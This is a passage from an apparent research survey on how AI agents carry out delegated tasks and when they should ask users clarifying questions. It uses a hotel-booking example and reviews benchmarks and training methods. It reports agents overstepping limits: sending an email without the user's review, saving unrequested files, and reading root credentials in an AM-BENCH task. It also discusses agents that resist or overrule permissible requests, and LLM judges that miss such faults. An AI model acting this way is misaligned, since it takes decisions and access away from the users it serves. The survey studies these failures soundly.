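The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without their approval. In a milder case, the agent planned a two-day schedule. The students rated the task 4.30 for success, but eight were surprised that the agent had also saved a file in their folder.

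The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected their reactions. It is hard to call the agent's action unauthorised, because the task was to have the email sent. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The instruction authorised sending, but the students evidently wanted to see the email first. Checking the agent's conduct against the written instruction would therefore probably have shown no breach, whereas measuring perceived fidelity would have shown one.

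Regret does not reveal every failure of fidelity either. A user who approves a summary reading "accessible room, £112, free cancellation" has authorised the booking, and will not regret it until their mother arrives and finds that the room does not meet her needs.

### Simulated users with a hidden request

To measure delegation fidelity, an evaluator needs to know what the user wanted. Many tests therefore use a language model to simulate the user. The model receives a full description of what the user wants and converses with the agent, which sees only what the simulated user tells it. The evaluator can then compare the result with the hidden description to find out how much the agent failed to elicit.

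One such test is τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in its 165 tasks. The models tended to supply all the information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. A test with such simulated users would underestimate elicitation loss, because real people leave more out.

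An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found differences of up to nine percentage points between simulators. The simulated users were also worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other people.

Replacing the simulator with people still leaves some difficulties. The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues were playing customers from written instructions. If the instructions for a hotel task didn't mention a bath, neither a person nor a model would have reason to object to one. A hidden request can reveal something the agent failed to ask about only if the request's author thought of it.

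### Language models as judges

An evaluator can also give a language model the record of a task and have it judge whether the agent did what the user wanted. The verdict depends heavily on how much of the record the judge is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because their text was identical. When the same model checked every step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

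A judge that reads only "I've booked your mother a step-free room" is in the same position. If it also saw the tool calls, it could detect that the agent had asked for a lift instead of level access, but it might still miss the substitution. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists "argument blindness", a failure to detect wrong values in a tool call, among the known faults of such judges. Every step in the log might also look normal if the server ignored a correct filter.

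Judges also have trouble detecting actions that nobody asked for. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges that read the records of web agents scored only 27% to 34% for detecting unintended side effects, compared with 84% to 90% for detecting needless repetition, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The sample contained just 19 runs with side effects, so the side-effect figure is rough. Judges can also be too harsh. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that marked successful runs as failures because they relied too much on the last screenshot or because the change wasn't visible on the screen.

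Judges do much better with a written checklist. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones for users with particular preferences, a model and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs. This is good evidence that a model can apply a checklist much as a person would, but not that the checklist captures what the user meant. For example, if the criterion is "books a room marked accessible", the model and the annotator will both pass a room with that label in a hotel with six steps, even if the user needs step-free access.

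### Ratings and the user's own choice

Users know things about their intent that no checklist includes, and their ratings can reveal problems that don't show up in a success rate. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents for tasks such as planning a holiday. The tasks were chosen to be easy, and participants mostly succeeded and were generally impressed. They still struggled with agents that produced too much to read and presumed trust they hadn't earned. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's automatic score, which checks the final state of a database, had little relation to the quality people perceived.

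But users can rate only what they have noticed. The user who books the hotel would probably rate the booking the day they make it, from a confirmation page, before the mother has to climb the steps.

The remaining reference point is what the user would have chosen. Ferreira needs something like this to identify the best permitted action, and proposes getting it from a benchmark in tests and from the record and the principal's corrections in ordinary use. A researcher could have people search for a hotel themselves and then give the agent the same task. A mismatch would prove little, though, because a dozen hotels might suit the mother equally well. The user might also overlook the steps, and then an agent that found a better hotel would seem unfaithful. And, as Bates argued, searching can change what people want.

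Asking the user for a set of acceptable hotels would be fairer than asking for a single choice. After the agent has booked, the researcher could show the user photographs and reviews of every hotel the agent might have chosen, and ask them to mark every one they would accept. The agent passes if it booked one of those. This would reveal the problem with the bath, as long as there was a photograph of the bathroom. It would also judge the agent partly on preferences the user formed only while looking at the pictures, so the researcher would need to ask which preferences the user already had. Photographs don't show how noisy a street is at night, and the mother could report on noise only for the hotel where she stayed.

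## When a question to the user is worth its cost

The user never mentioned baths, but the agent could have settled the matter with one question. If it asked about everything the message left open, though, the user would do much of the work.

A simple rule for deciding when to ask compares four quantities. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is about to act on the wrong reading of the request, $L$ the loss if it does, $r$ the chance that a question prevents the mistake, and $c$ the cost to the user of dealing with the question. If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks first, the user pays $c$ for certain and the mistake still happens with probability $(1-r)p$, so the expected loss is $c + (1-r)pL$. Asking is better when

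$$r\,p\,L > c$$

Suppose the user had not asked for a refundable room, and the agent is about to make a booking it can't cancel for a room with a bath. In invented units, $p = 0.3$, $L = 90$, $r = 0.8$ and $c = 5$. Then $rpL$ is 21.6, well above $c$, so the agent should ask. With a refundable booking, the user can cancel after noticing the bath, so $L$ might be only 10. Then $rpL$ is 2.4, below $c$, and the agent should act.

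A question is worth asking when the level of doubt exceeds $c/(rL)$. This threshold is about 7% before the non-refundable booking and 62.5% before the refundable one.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

The rule is a simple case of the value of information, which is how much the information is expected to improve a decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

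Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Their agent gives a probability to each thing the user might want. These probabilities are its belief $b$, and $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action under that belief. For a possible question $q$, the agent imagines each answer $y$, works out its new belief $b_y$, and averages:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

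The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting $c$, and acts when no question is worth more than $c$. If a question either exposes the mistake or changes nothing, its value is $rpL$. In one comparison, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, while each question subtracted 0.05 in both tasks. In the diagnosis task, the agent kept asking questions for several rounds after a rival that used a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

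Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), had already used this kind of reasoning for office software. The paper sets out twelve principles for programs that share control with their users, and illustrates them with LookOut, which read a user's emails and offered to put meetings in the calendar. From the words in an email, LookOut estimated the probability $p(G \mid E)$ that the user had the goal $G$ of scheduling something, given the evidence $E$. The expected utility of acting was then

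$$eu(A \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\,u(A,G) + [1 - p(G \mid E)]\,u(A,\neg G)$$

where $u(A,G)$ is the utility of acting when the user has the goal and $u(A,\neg G)$ the utility of acting when they don't. Horvitz wrote similar expressions for doing nothing and for asking. These utilities are invented:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

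If $p$ is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth $p$, asking is worth $0.7 + 0.2p$, and doing nothing is worth $1 - p$. Doing nothing is therefore best when $p$ is below 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and 0.875, and acting is best above that. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help then matters more.

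LookOut had to guess whether the user wanted any help, but the hotel agent already has an instruction, so doing nothing is mainly an option for extras. The agent should probably skip travel insurance without asking, since the user gave no sign of wanting any.

### Questions that come out of a search

Some questions arise only once the agent has started work. Suppose the search shows that no step-free room near the hospital is refundable. The agent can then ask whether step-free access or a refundable booking matters more, but the user could not have foreseen that question without knowing what Leeds hotels offer. Asking it at the start would have been premature, because some hotel might have offered both.

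*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate model reads the result of each tool call and asks the user a question only if the result reveals missing information or an ambiguity. In the paper's example, a call fails because a detail is missing, the model asks the user for it, and the agent sends a corrected call.

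The agent's questions can have three different purposes:

| Purpose | Example | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| To learn what the user meant | "Does 'close' mean close enough to walk?" | When the two readings lead to different hotels |
| To learn which requirement to give up | "No step-free room is refundable: which matters more?" | When the search finds nothing that meets every requirement |
| To get confirmation | "Shall I book this room for £112 a night?" | Just before a step that is hard to undo |

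Better language understanding reduces the need to ask what a user means, but it doesn't show which requirements the user would give up. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested agents on car searches that were fully specified and matched no car. The agent had to infer each simulated buyer's priorities from the conversation and drop the least important requirement. The most accurate method chose correctly 56% of the time. If a hotel agent did no better, $p$ would be 0.44. With the other numbers from the non-refundable booking, $rpL$ would be about 32, so the agent should ask. The test used small models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may guess better.

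Sometimes the user won't relax any requirement, and the agent should then report that no hotel meets them all. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that had to choose at every turn between planning a trip, asking about missing or conflicting requirements, and reporting that no solution exists. The models still made mistakes in that choice.

A request for confirmation helps only if it shows the user what could be wrong. "Shall I book this accessible room?" repeats the site's label, so the user will probably agree, and $r$ is close to zero. "The listing says accessible, but I can't find a photograph of the entrance. Shall I book it?" gives the user a reason to stop the booking.

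### Answers that would change nothing

The agent can skip a question if the answer would make no difference to the booking. For example, if every hotel on its shortlist has a walk-in shower, it needn't ask about baths.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, calculate how much a missing fact matters. Their test consists of 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers or nurses, in which another person knows facts that the agent doesn't. For a hidden fact $h$, they compute the regret

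$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x; \text{without } h),\ \ell(x; \text{with } h)\}$$

where $\ell$ is how far plan $x$ falls short of the best plan, with and without the fact. The formula finds the plan whose worse case is least bad. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking. This calculation also avoids the need to estimate $p$.

In one task, a sweet manufacturer's records contain out-of-date prices. Using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the agent doesn't need to know that price. The true price of maltose does change the recipe. In another task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. An early return time for the first vehicle changes the best plan, but a similar deadline for the second does not, even though both sound equally important.

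An agent that asks whatever would most reduce its uncertainty can waste the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods that rate a question by how much information it yields. Its own method, REVOIR, instead estimates how much the answer would improve the result.

The value of a question can also change as the agent learns more. In the ride-sharing task, a 25-minute limit on each journey changes the best plan only once the agent knows the other hidden facts. Similarly, if the agent dismissed the question about baths, it should reconsider after finding that the only quiet hotel within the budget has no showers. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it could miss two facts that matter only in combination.

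### How reliable the four numbers are

Agents can misjudge $p$. Dong and colleagues found that the probabilities their models gave were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis. A narrow interface adds errors that the agent has no reason to suspect. If the site silently dropped the access filter, the agent might put the risk of a wrong booking at 2%, which makes $rpL$ 1.44, and go ahead. Asking the user would hardly help, because the user doesn't know about the six steps either, so the agent would have to ask the hotel.

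The agent rarely knows $L$, but a rough estimate is often enough. With the other numbers unchanged, asking is worthwhile whenever $L$ is above about 21, or roughly four times the trouble of answering. An unusable room is surely worse than that. Comparing the user's trouble with the mother's is harder, since the user answers the questions and the mother has to stay in the room. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves, but few people would want to do that for a hotel booking.

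The chance $r$ depends partly on how the question is worded. "Is there anything else I should know?" works only if the user thinks of the bath, which they didn't do when they wrote the message. People also answer incompletely. In Tang and colleagues' study, 19 participants played the person with the missing facts. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. The participants were reacting to plans and had the facts on a list, so this is only a rough guide to how users answer questions about their own needs. In the non-refundable example, asking is worthwhile as long as $r$ is above about 0.19.

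The simple rule ignores the chance that a careless answer will turn a correct reading into a wrong one. If this happens in 10% of the cases where the agent was right, the expected harm is $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 90 = 6.3$, and the benefit of asking falls from 21.6 to 15.3. In theory, information never has negative value, leaving aside the effort of getting it, because a decision-maker can disregard it. But that assumes the agent knows how far to trust the answer. An agent that treats every reply as a firm instruction can do worse than if it had not asked.

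Some users have no settled preference for the agent to infer. They may never have thought about whether a refund matters more than avoiding steps. A question can still help by getting them to decide, provided it gives the consequences: "If you take the step-free room and the surgeon keeps her in, you'll lose £330."

The formula also simplifies the cost $c$. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, which they describe as a first approximation. But the user delegated the booking to avoid thinking about it, so the fifth interruption is probably more annoying than the first. If each question is worth 21.6, the first costs 5, and the cost doubles each time, the agent should stop after three questions because the fourth would cost 40. Dong and colleagues also point out that questions can require users to reveal sensitive information. The user might prefer a slightly worse hotel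 to discussing their mother's medical condition.

### Resisting a permissible request

Although most requests an agent receives are harmless, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that simply carrying them out is risky. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. They argue that safety training and system instructions determine this zone for current AI systems, and that a model complies with anything that doesn't break a firm rule.

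The danger grows when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the user's agent asks a second agent for "an accessible hotel", and the second asks a third to tick the box. Every request is permissible, but nobody checks what kind of access the mother needs. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning they notice when a safe request is too ambiguous in its context, then challenge the sender or ask a human to check. This would have helped GPT-5's sub-agent when it kept finding a novel called *The Calamity Club* while searching for a film of that name.

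Such agents might ask too many questions. If they often query harmless requests, users will stop reading the questions and approve everything, which raises the total cost and lowers $r$. A user who has clicked "yes" nine times may well click it again when the tenth message mentions six steps. Tomašev and colleagues call this problem alarm fatigue. They propose that agents proceed without interruption when little is at stake or uncertainty is low, and demand more attention from people as uncertainty rises.

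This proposal is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it or specify how much ambiguity should trigger a challenge. The decision rule is one way to set that threshold. It also suggests that agents should question one another more readily than they question people. If asking the second agent is a tiny burden compared with interrupting the user, even a small doubt is worth raising with it. Only questions that no agent in the chain can answer need to reach the user.

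An agent that resists harmless requests could also start to overrule its user. Raising doubts openly helps prevent this because it leaves the decision with the user, whereas an agent that privately decides what the user really wants takes that decision away.

### Alternatives to asking

The agent can often limit the damage from a wrong guess without asking anything first. One way is to take a step that the user can reverse. LookOut created tentative appointments for the user to edit, and an agent can reserve a refundable room. These are the expected costs if the refundable rate adds 4 units to the price and the other numbers stay the same:

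| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Books the non-refundable room without asking | 27 |
| Asks, then books a non-refundable room | 10.4 |
| Books a refundable room, and the user always notices a mistake in time | 7 |
| Books a refundable room, and the user notices half the time | 19 |

For the refundable booking to be better than asking, the user would have to notice a mistake before the cancellation deadline at least 86% of the time. That is plausible for a wrong date, which appears on the confirmation, but not for steps at the front door. The agent can also do both by reserving the room and then sending its question. The user can answer when convenient before the deadline, and the room won't sell out in the meantime.

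REVOIR makes a similar calculation. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it asked fewer clarifying questions and relied more on their corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users, who may overlook errors that a simulated user would catch.

The agent can also offer several options at once. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) describes a system that, when requirements conflict, looks for the smallest changes that would make the request possible and presents all the options together, so that the user can settle every conflict in one reply. The hotel agent could offer a step-free room without a refund, a refundable room with two steps, and a refundable step-free room for £135. This takes longer to read than a yes-or-no question, but the user sees what each choice involves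 and may realise they can spend more.

Horvitz also recommended that when a program was unsure, it should aim for "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Similarly, an agent that can't choose between two hotels could send the user both options and leave the booking to them.

The alternative that takes the least effort is for the agent to act and state its assumption: "I've assumed she can't climb into a bath, so I only considered rooms with a walk-in shower." The user only has to reply if the assumption is wrong. This works for guesses that are probably correct and easy to reverse, as long as the user reads them. The agent should therefore put the assumption at the top of its message, above the booking reference and the hotel's terms.

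## How well agents ask

An agent can judge whether a question is worth asking only if it notices that something is missing from the instruction. Researchers test this by removing part of a complete instruction and recording whether the agent asks for the missing part or guesses.

### Deleting part of a complete instruction

In *LHAW* (February 2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues built such a test from three existing sets of tasks: office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro) and jobs that need several online tools (MCP-Atlas). They chose tasks that leading models did reasonably well on with the full instruction, so that later failures would mostly reflect the missing information.

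A language model split each instruction into pieces and sorted them into four types. The goal is what the agent should produce, constraints are the rules and limits, inputs are the sources to use, and context is background knowledge. The model also rated each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much it mattered and for how easily an agent could guess it:

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

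In the hotel message, the arrival date matters and nobody could guess it, so its priority is 1. "Leeds" matters just as much, but an agent might work it out from the hospital's name, so its priority might be 0.5.

The researchers deleted one or two pieces from each instruction, ran agents on the result several times, and classified each gap by what happened:

- Outcome-critical: every run failed.
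- Divergent: some runs succeeded, and the runs ended in different ways.
- Benign: every run succeeded, because the agent filled the gap itself.

The researchers dropped cases where deleting information from the message had created a different but valid task. Without the £120 limit, for example, every run might book the same £150 hotel, which is a correct response to the shorter message. This left 285 incomplete tasks.

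Agents attempted tasks with part of the instruction deleted, both with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user knew the original instruction and answered only questions about the deleted part. On the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once in three attempts when the instructions were complete. With part of the instruction missing, it solved 47 without the question tool and 78 with it. Most of the improvement came from the outcome-critical tasks, where its success rate rose from 14% to 70%.

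These classes partly depend on the agent. On the outcome-critical software repairs, GPT-5.2 solved nothing without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases. In one task, "skyblue (#87CEEB)" became "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 30% of tasks after deletions but only 19% after vague rewording. The researchers suggest that agents may notice a missing detail but make confident assumptions about a vague phrase. So a user who writes "somewhere accessible" may get a worse result than one who doesn't mention access.

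### When the answer arrives

In that test the agents chose when to ask, so a poor result could come from a late question or a bad one. In May 2026, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* isolated the effect of timing. The researchers took 84 of the LHAW tasks, disabled the question tool and supplied the missing detail themselves, worded as an afterthought from the user. It arrived at one of five points, which they set using the length of runs with the complete instruction. These are the success rates on MCP-Atlas, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts worked:

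| When the missing detail arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An early answer about the goal restored nearly all the lost performance, but one that came 70% of the way through restored none of it. Answers that supplied a missing input lost their value more gradually, perhaps because agents found some inputs by exploring. The columns cover only 18 and 28 task-model pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

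When the goal was missing from the paper's software repair tasks, agents solved 46% of them without an answer and 71% when the answer came 90% of the way through. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. An agent can often rewrite code, but some other steps are final. In the hotel example, an answer about baths is useful until the agent books a non-refundable room, however long the search has taken.

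The researchers also ran three models through 100 sessions each of the office tasks and let them decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. That is late for a question about the goal, judging by the MCP-Atlas results. But on the office tasks, the researchers found no reliable effect of timing for questions about the goal, since agents mostly failed even with complete instructions.

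### The model and the software around it

Those models date from 2025. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer ones: GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. The researchers ran each model in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, though they used it to polish their text.

Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, context (including inputs) or constraints were ambiguous or missing. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and met all the original constraints, even those it had never seen.

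| Version of the task | Runs that succeeded | Runs that asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25% | 13% | 32% |
| Goal missing | 13% | 32% | 37% |
| Context ambiguous | 28% | 12% | 34% |
| Context missing | 19% | 16% | 29% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 34% | 6% | 37% |
| Constraint missing | 0% | 5% | 3% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, a gap that is hard to overlook. They asked least often when a constraint was missing, because they could finish the work without it. They completed 78% of those tasks and broke at least one unstated rule every time. It is harsh to penalize agents for breaking rules they had never seen, but some actions should have prompted a question anyway. In a task about creating online storage, agents that weren't given the rule read a file of root credentials, which give full control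 of an account. The user's unstated objection to a bath is also a missing constraint, and an agent that books without checking is doing what MANDATE calls under-escalation.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. For each run in which an agent asked, Huang and colleagues substituted the average success of the same model and harness on the complete task. In the last column, they therefore assume that one request would have recovered everything missing, which is optimistic.

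The harness had more effect than the model on how often agents asked. In NullClaw they asked in 27% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. Because only one of the four differed much from the rest, this shows that a harness can greatly change how often agents ask, but not that most do. Average success varied more between models than between harnesses, and the best harness depended on the model. GLM-5.3 did best in NanoBot, where it succeeded 31% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 5% of the time there.

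### Why the rate of asking is a poor score

The same model's asking rate can change a great deal between tests, so a high rate may not mean that a model is cautious, or a low one that it is reckless. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs on the office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The timing study used tasks from the same set and found rates of 52%, 23% and 0% respectively. Differences in the choice of tasks and the set-up were evidently enough to change the rates this much.

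A sentence in the prompt can also change how often an agent asks questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, but only 124 when they described the user as very busy. The questions also recovered less of the lost performance when the user was described as busy.

Even a stable rate wouldn't show whether the agent asked at the right times. Suppose two agents receive the same 100 requests, half of them incomplete. If one asks about only the 50 incomplete requests and the other about only the 50 complete ones, both have an asking rate of 50%.

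The rate also doesn't measure whether the answers helped. On MCP-Atlas, the share of tasks solved rose by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they could ask questions. Claude asked far fewer, so its gain per question was more than twice as large. Pu and colleagues also used a language model to look for faults in the questions. The fault it found most often was poor wording, mainly several questions packed into one.

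Knowing when to ask is therefore a different skill from asking a useful question. Four methods published between June and October 2026 are designed to improve one or both.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) changes only the agent's prompt. At each step the agent writes down two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is its uncertainty about the request, $u$. A value of 0 means the user has specified everything relevant, 0.5 means at least one preference is open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The second is its confidence, $c$, that its next action will help. If $u$ is at least 0.5, the agent must ask the user for clarification.

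A single confidence score can't separate doubt about the request from doubt about the action. An agent that doesn't know whether the mother can use a bath is uncertain about the request and should ask the user. An agent that knows she needs quiet but can't search for it is uncertain only about its action. Asking the user what they meant would not help, but reading reviews might.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on online shopping and simulated household chores. Half the tasks lacked a detail, such as the colour of a shirt or the object to move. The main measure was F1, a kind of average of precision (of the tasks where the agent asked, the share that lacked a detail) and recall (of the tasks that lacked a detail, the share where the agent asked). F1 averaged 0.68 for the chores and 0.46 for shopping, higher than for two rival prompts that used a single confidence score.

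An agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The share of correct decisions is more informative, because constant asking would score only 50%. By that measure, the method averaged 68% on the chores, which shows some skill, but 49% on shopping, no better than constant asking. Individual models varied widely. On shopping, GLM-4.7 decided correctly 72% of the time, while GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests.

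Across all the tests, including ones with no deliberate gaps, task success was 27.0% with the two numbers and 28.6% with the simplest rival prompt. Matsnev thinks the extra assessment takes reasoning away from the task. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference this small could also be due to chance.

### Rewarding an informative answer

The other methods train a model by trial and error. Deng and colleagues, whose system uses a separate model to ask questions, reward it when an answer makes the user's true goal easier to predict. They used a version of τ-bench in which the agent starts with a vague instruction and the simulated user knows the full goal. If $G$ is that goal, $L$ its length in tokens, $x$ the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer, the reward is

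$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to the goal including a walk-in shower, and the user's answer raises this to 0.9. The difference in brackets is then $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.1. Asking nothing scores zero, so a question that only adds confusion scores lower than that.

During training, the model writes several questions for the same situation, and the simulated user answers each one. The model then becomes more likely to ask the questions that earned above-average rewards. The simulated user reveals a detail only in reply to a specific question, so "Is there anything else?" earns little reward.

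Deng and colleagues tested the trained model alongside five agents. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. In a separate experiment, allowing more questions raised success up to a point, then success levelled off or declined.

The gain looks modest partly because missing information caused only some of the failures. One of the five agents succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained model's help, and only 18% when it received the full goal at the start.

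Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, published in September, use a similar measure for answering questions about tables and texts. Their system, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps a model predict the correct final answer:

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h \setminus u)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the conversation, and $h \setminus u$ is the same conversation without the user's reply. Li and colleagues call the measure counterfactual information gain because it compares the two conversations. The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, $P_{\text{ref}}$, so the standard doesn't shift during training. When they used the model being trained instead, the overall answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.61. Deng and colleagues also used the model being trained but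 still saw steady improvement, so a frozen copy may not always be necessary.

In one example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. A model working from a prompt alone asked for "more context", the user rephrased the question, and the model answered incorrectly. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

This reward can't teach a model to start asking, because a run without a question earns nothing from it either way. CIGAsk therefore has a second reward: +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, −0.3 for failing to, −0.3 for asking about a clear request, and 0 for answering a clear request directly. Somebody has to label every training example as ambiguous or clear. Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed:

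| Rewards used | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.77 |
| Only the reward for when to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.70 |
| Only the reward for informative answers | 17% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.66 |

The score measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct one. Without the reward for when to ask, the model failed to ask about most of the ambiguous requests. It still asked about most of them without the reward for informative answers, but its questions helped less. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

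CIGAsk still asks too often. It asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear requests, and since only about 16% of the requests in this set are ambiguous, roughly three in five of its interruptions were unnecessary. Asking every time is much worse, though. The untrained model scored 0.18 when a prompt forced it to ask every time, compared with 0.31 when it always answered at once.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

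Like REVOIR, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) objects to rating questions by the information they yield. For example, if two flights by the same airline arrive at different times, asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help choose between them, but asking about an arrival deadline does.

CLEAT therefore measures how much a question improves the result. During training, the agent continues several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some continuations it first asks about a chosen detail $z$, and in the others it proceeds in its own way, which may include questions of its own. The value of asking at point $h$ is

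$$g(h,z) = Q(h,z) - V(h)$$

where $Q$ is the expected score when the agent asks about $z$ first, and $V$ is the expected score when it proceeds. This estimates the net benefit in the cost-benefit rule directly from trial runs, provided that the score includes the cost of asking.

In an invented example, the agent books a suitable room in 7 of 10 runs if it asks about baths and in 4 of 10 if it doesn't, so asking raises the success rate by 0.3. Later in training, the agent learns to infer the problem with baths from the knee operation and succeeds in 7 of 10 runs either way, so asking no longer helps. Huang and colleagues therefore keep repeating the comparison during training. When they stopped updating their estimates of how much questions help early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

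The comparisons train both the agent, which learns from the results of its own runs, and a small controller, which learns to predict $g$. In use, the controller asks about the detail with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, it lets the agent proceed.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On travel planning it reached 64%, compared with 50% for the next best method and 27% for the untrained model. Other gains were small, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecoms support.

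Huang and colleagues also trained a model with the reward from Deng and colleagues. The model solved 18% of the shop tasks in a newer version of τ-bench, compared with 21% for the untrained model and 33% for CLEAT. This supports the objection to rewarding information alone, but Huang and colleagues used their own version of a rival method, which may perform worse than the original.

### How the methods compare on the two skills

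| Method | What it learns from | Knowing when to ask | Asking a question that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsnev | Nothing, only a prompt | 68% of decisions correct on chores, 49% on shopping | Not tested: any question revealed the full request |
| Deng and colleagues | How much an answer reveals about the goal | No separate score | Task success up from 23.6% to 27.3% |
| CIGAsk | How much an answer helps predict the right reply, plus labels for ambiguity | Asked about 87% of ambiguous and 26% of clear requests | Answer score after asking up from 0.70 to 0.77 with the information reward |
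| CLEAT | Results with and without a question | 84% of decisions correct | Recovered 68% of the missing details |

The tasks differ, so the figures can't be compared to rank the methods. CIGAsk gives the clearest evidence that the skills are separate, because removing one reward mainly damaged one skill. But it only answers questions and doesn't use tools. CLEAT has scores for both skills and also improved tool-using agents' results, so it is the best supported of the four for an agent that books hotels.

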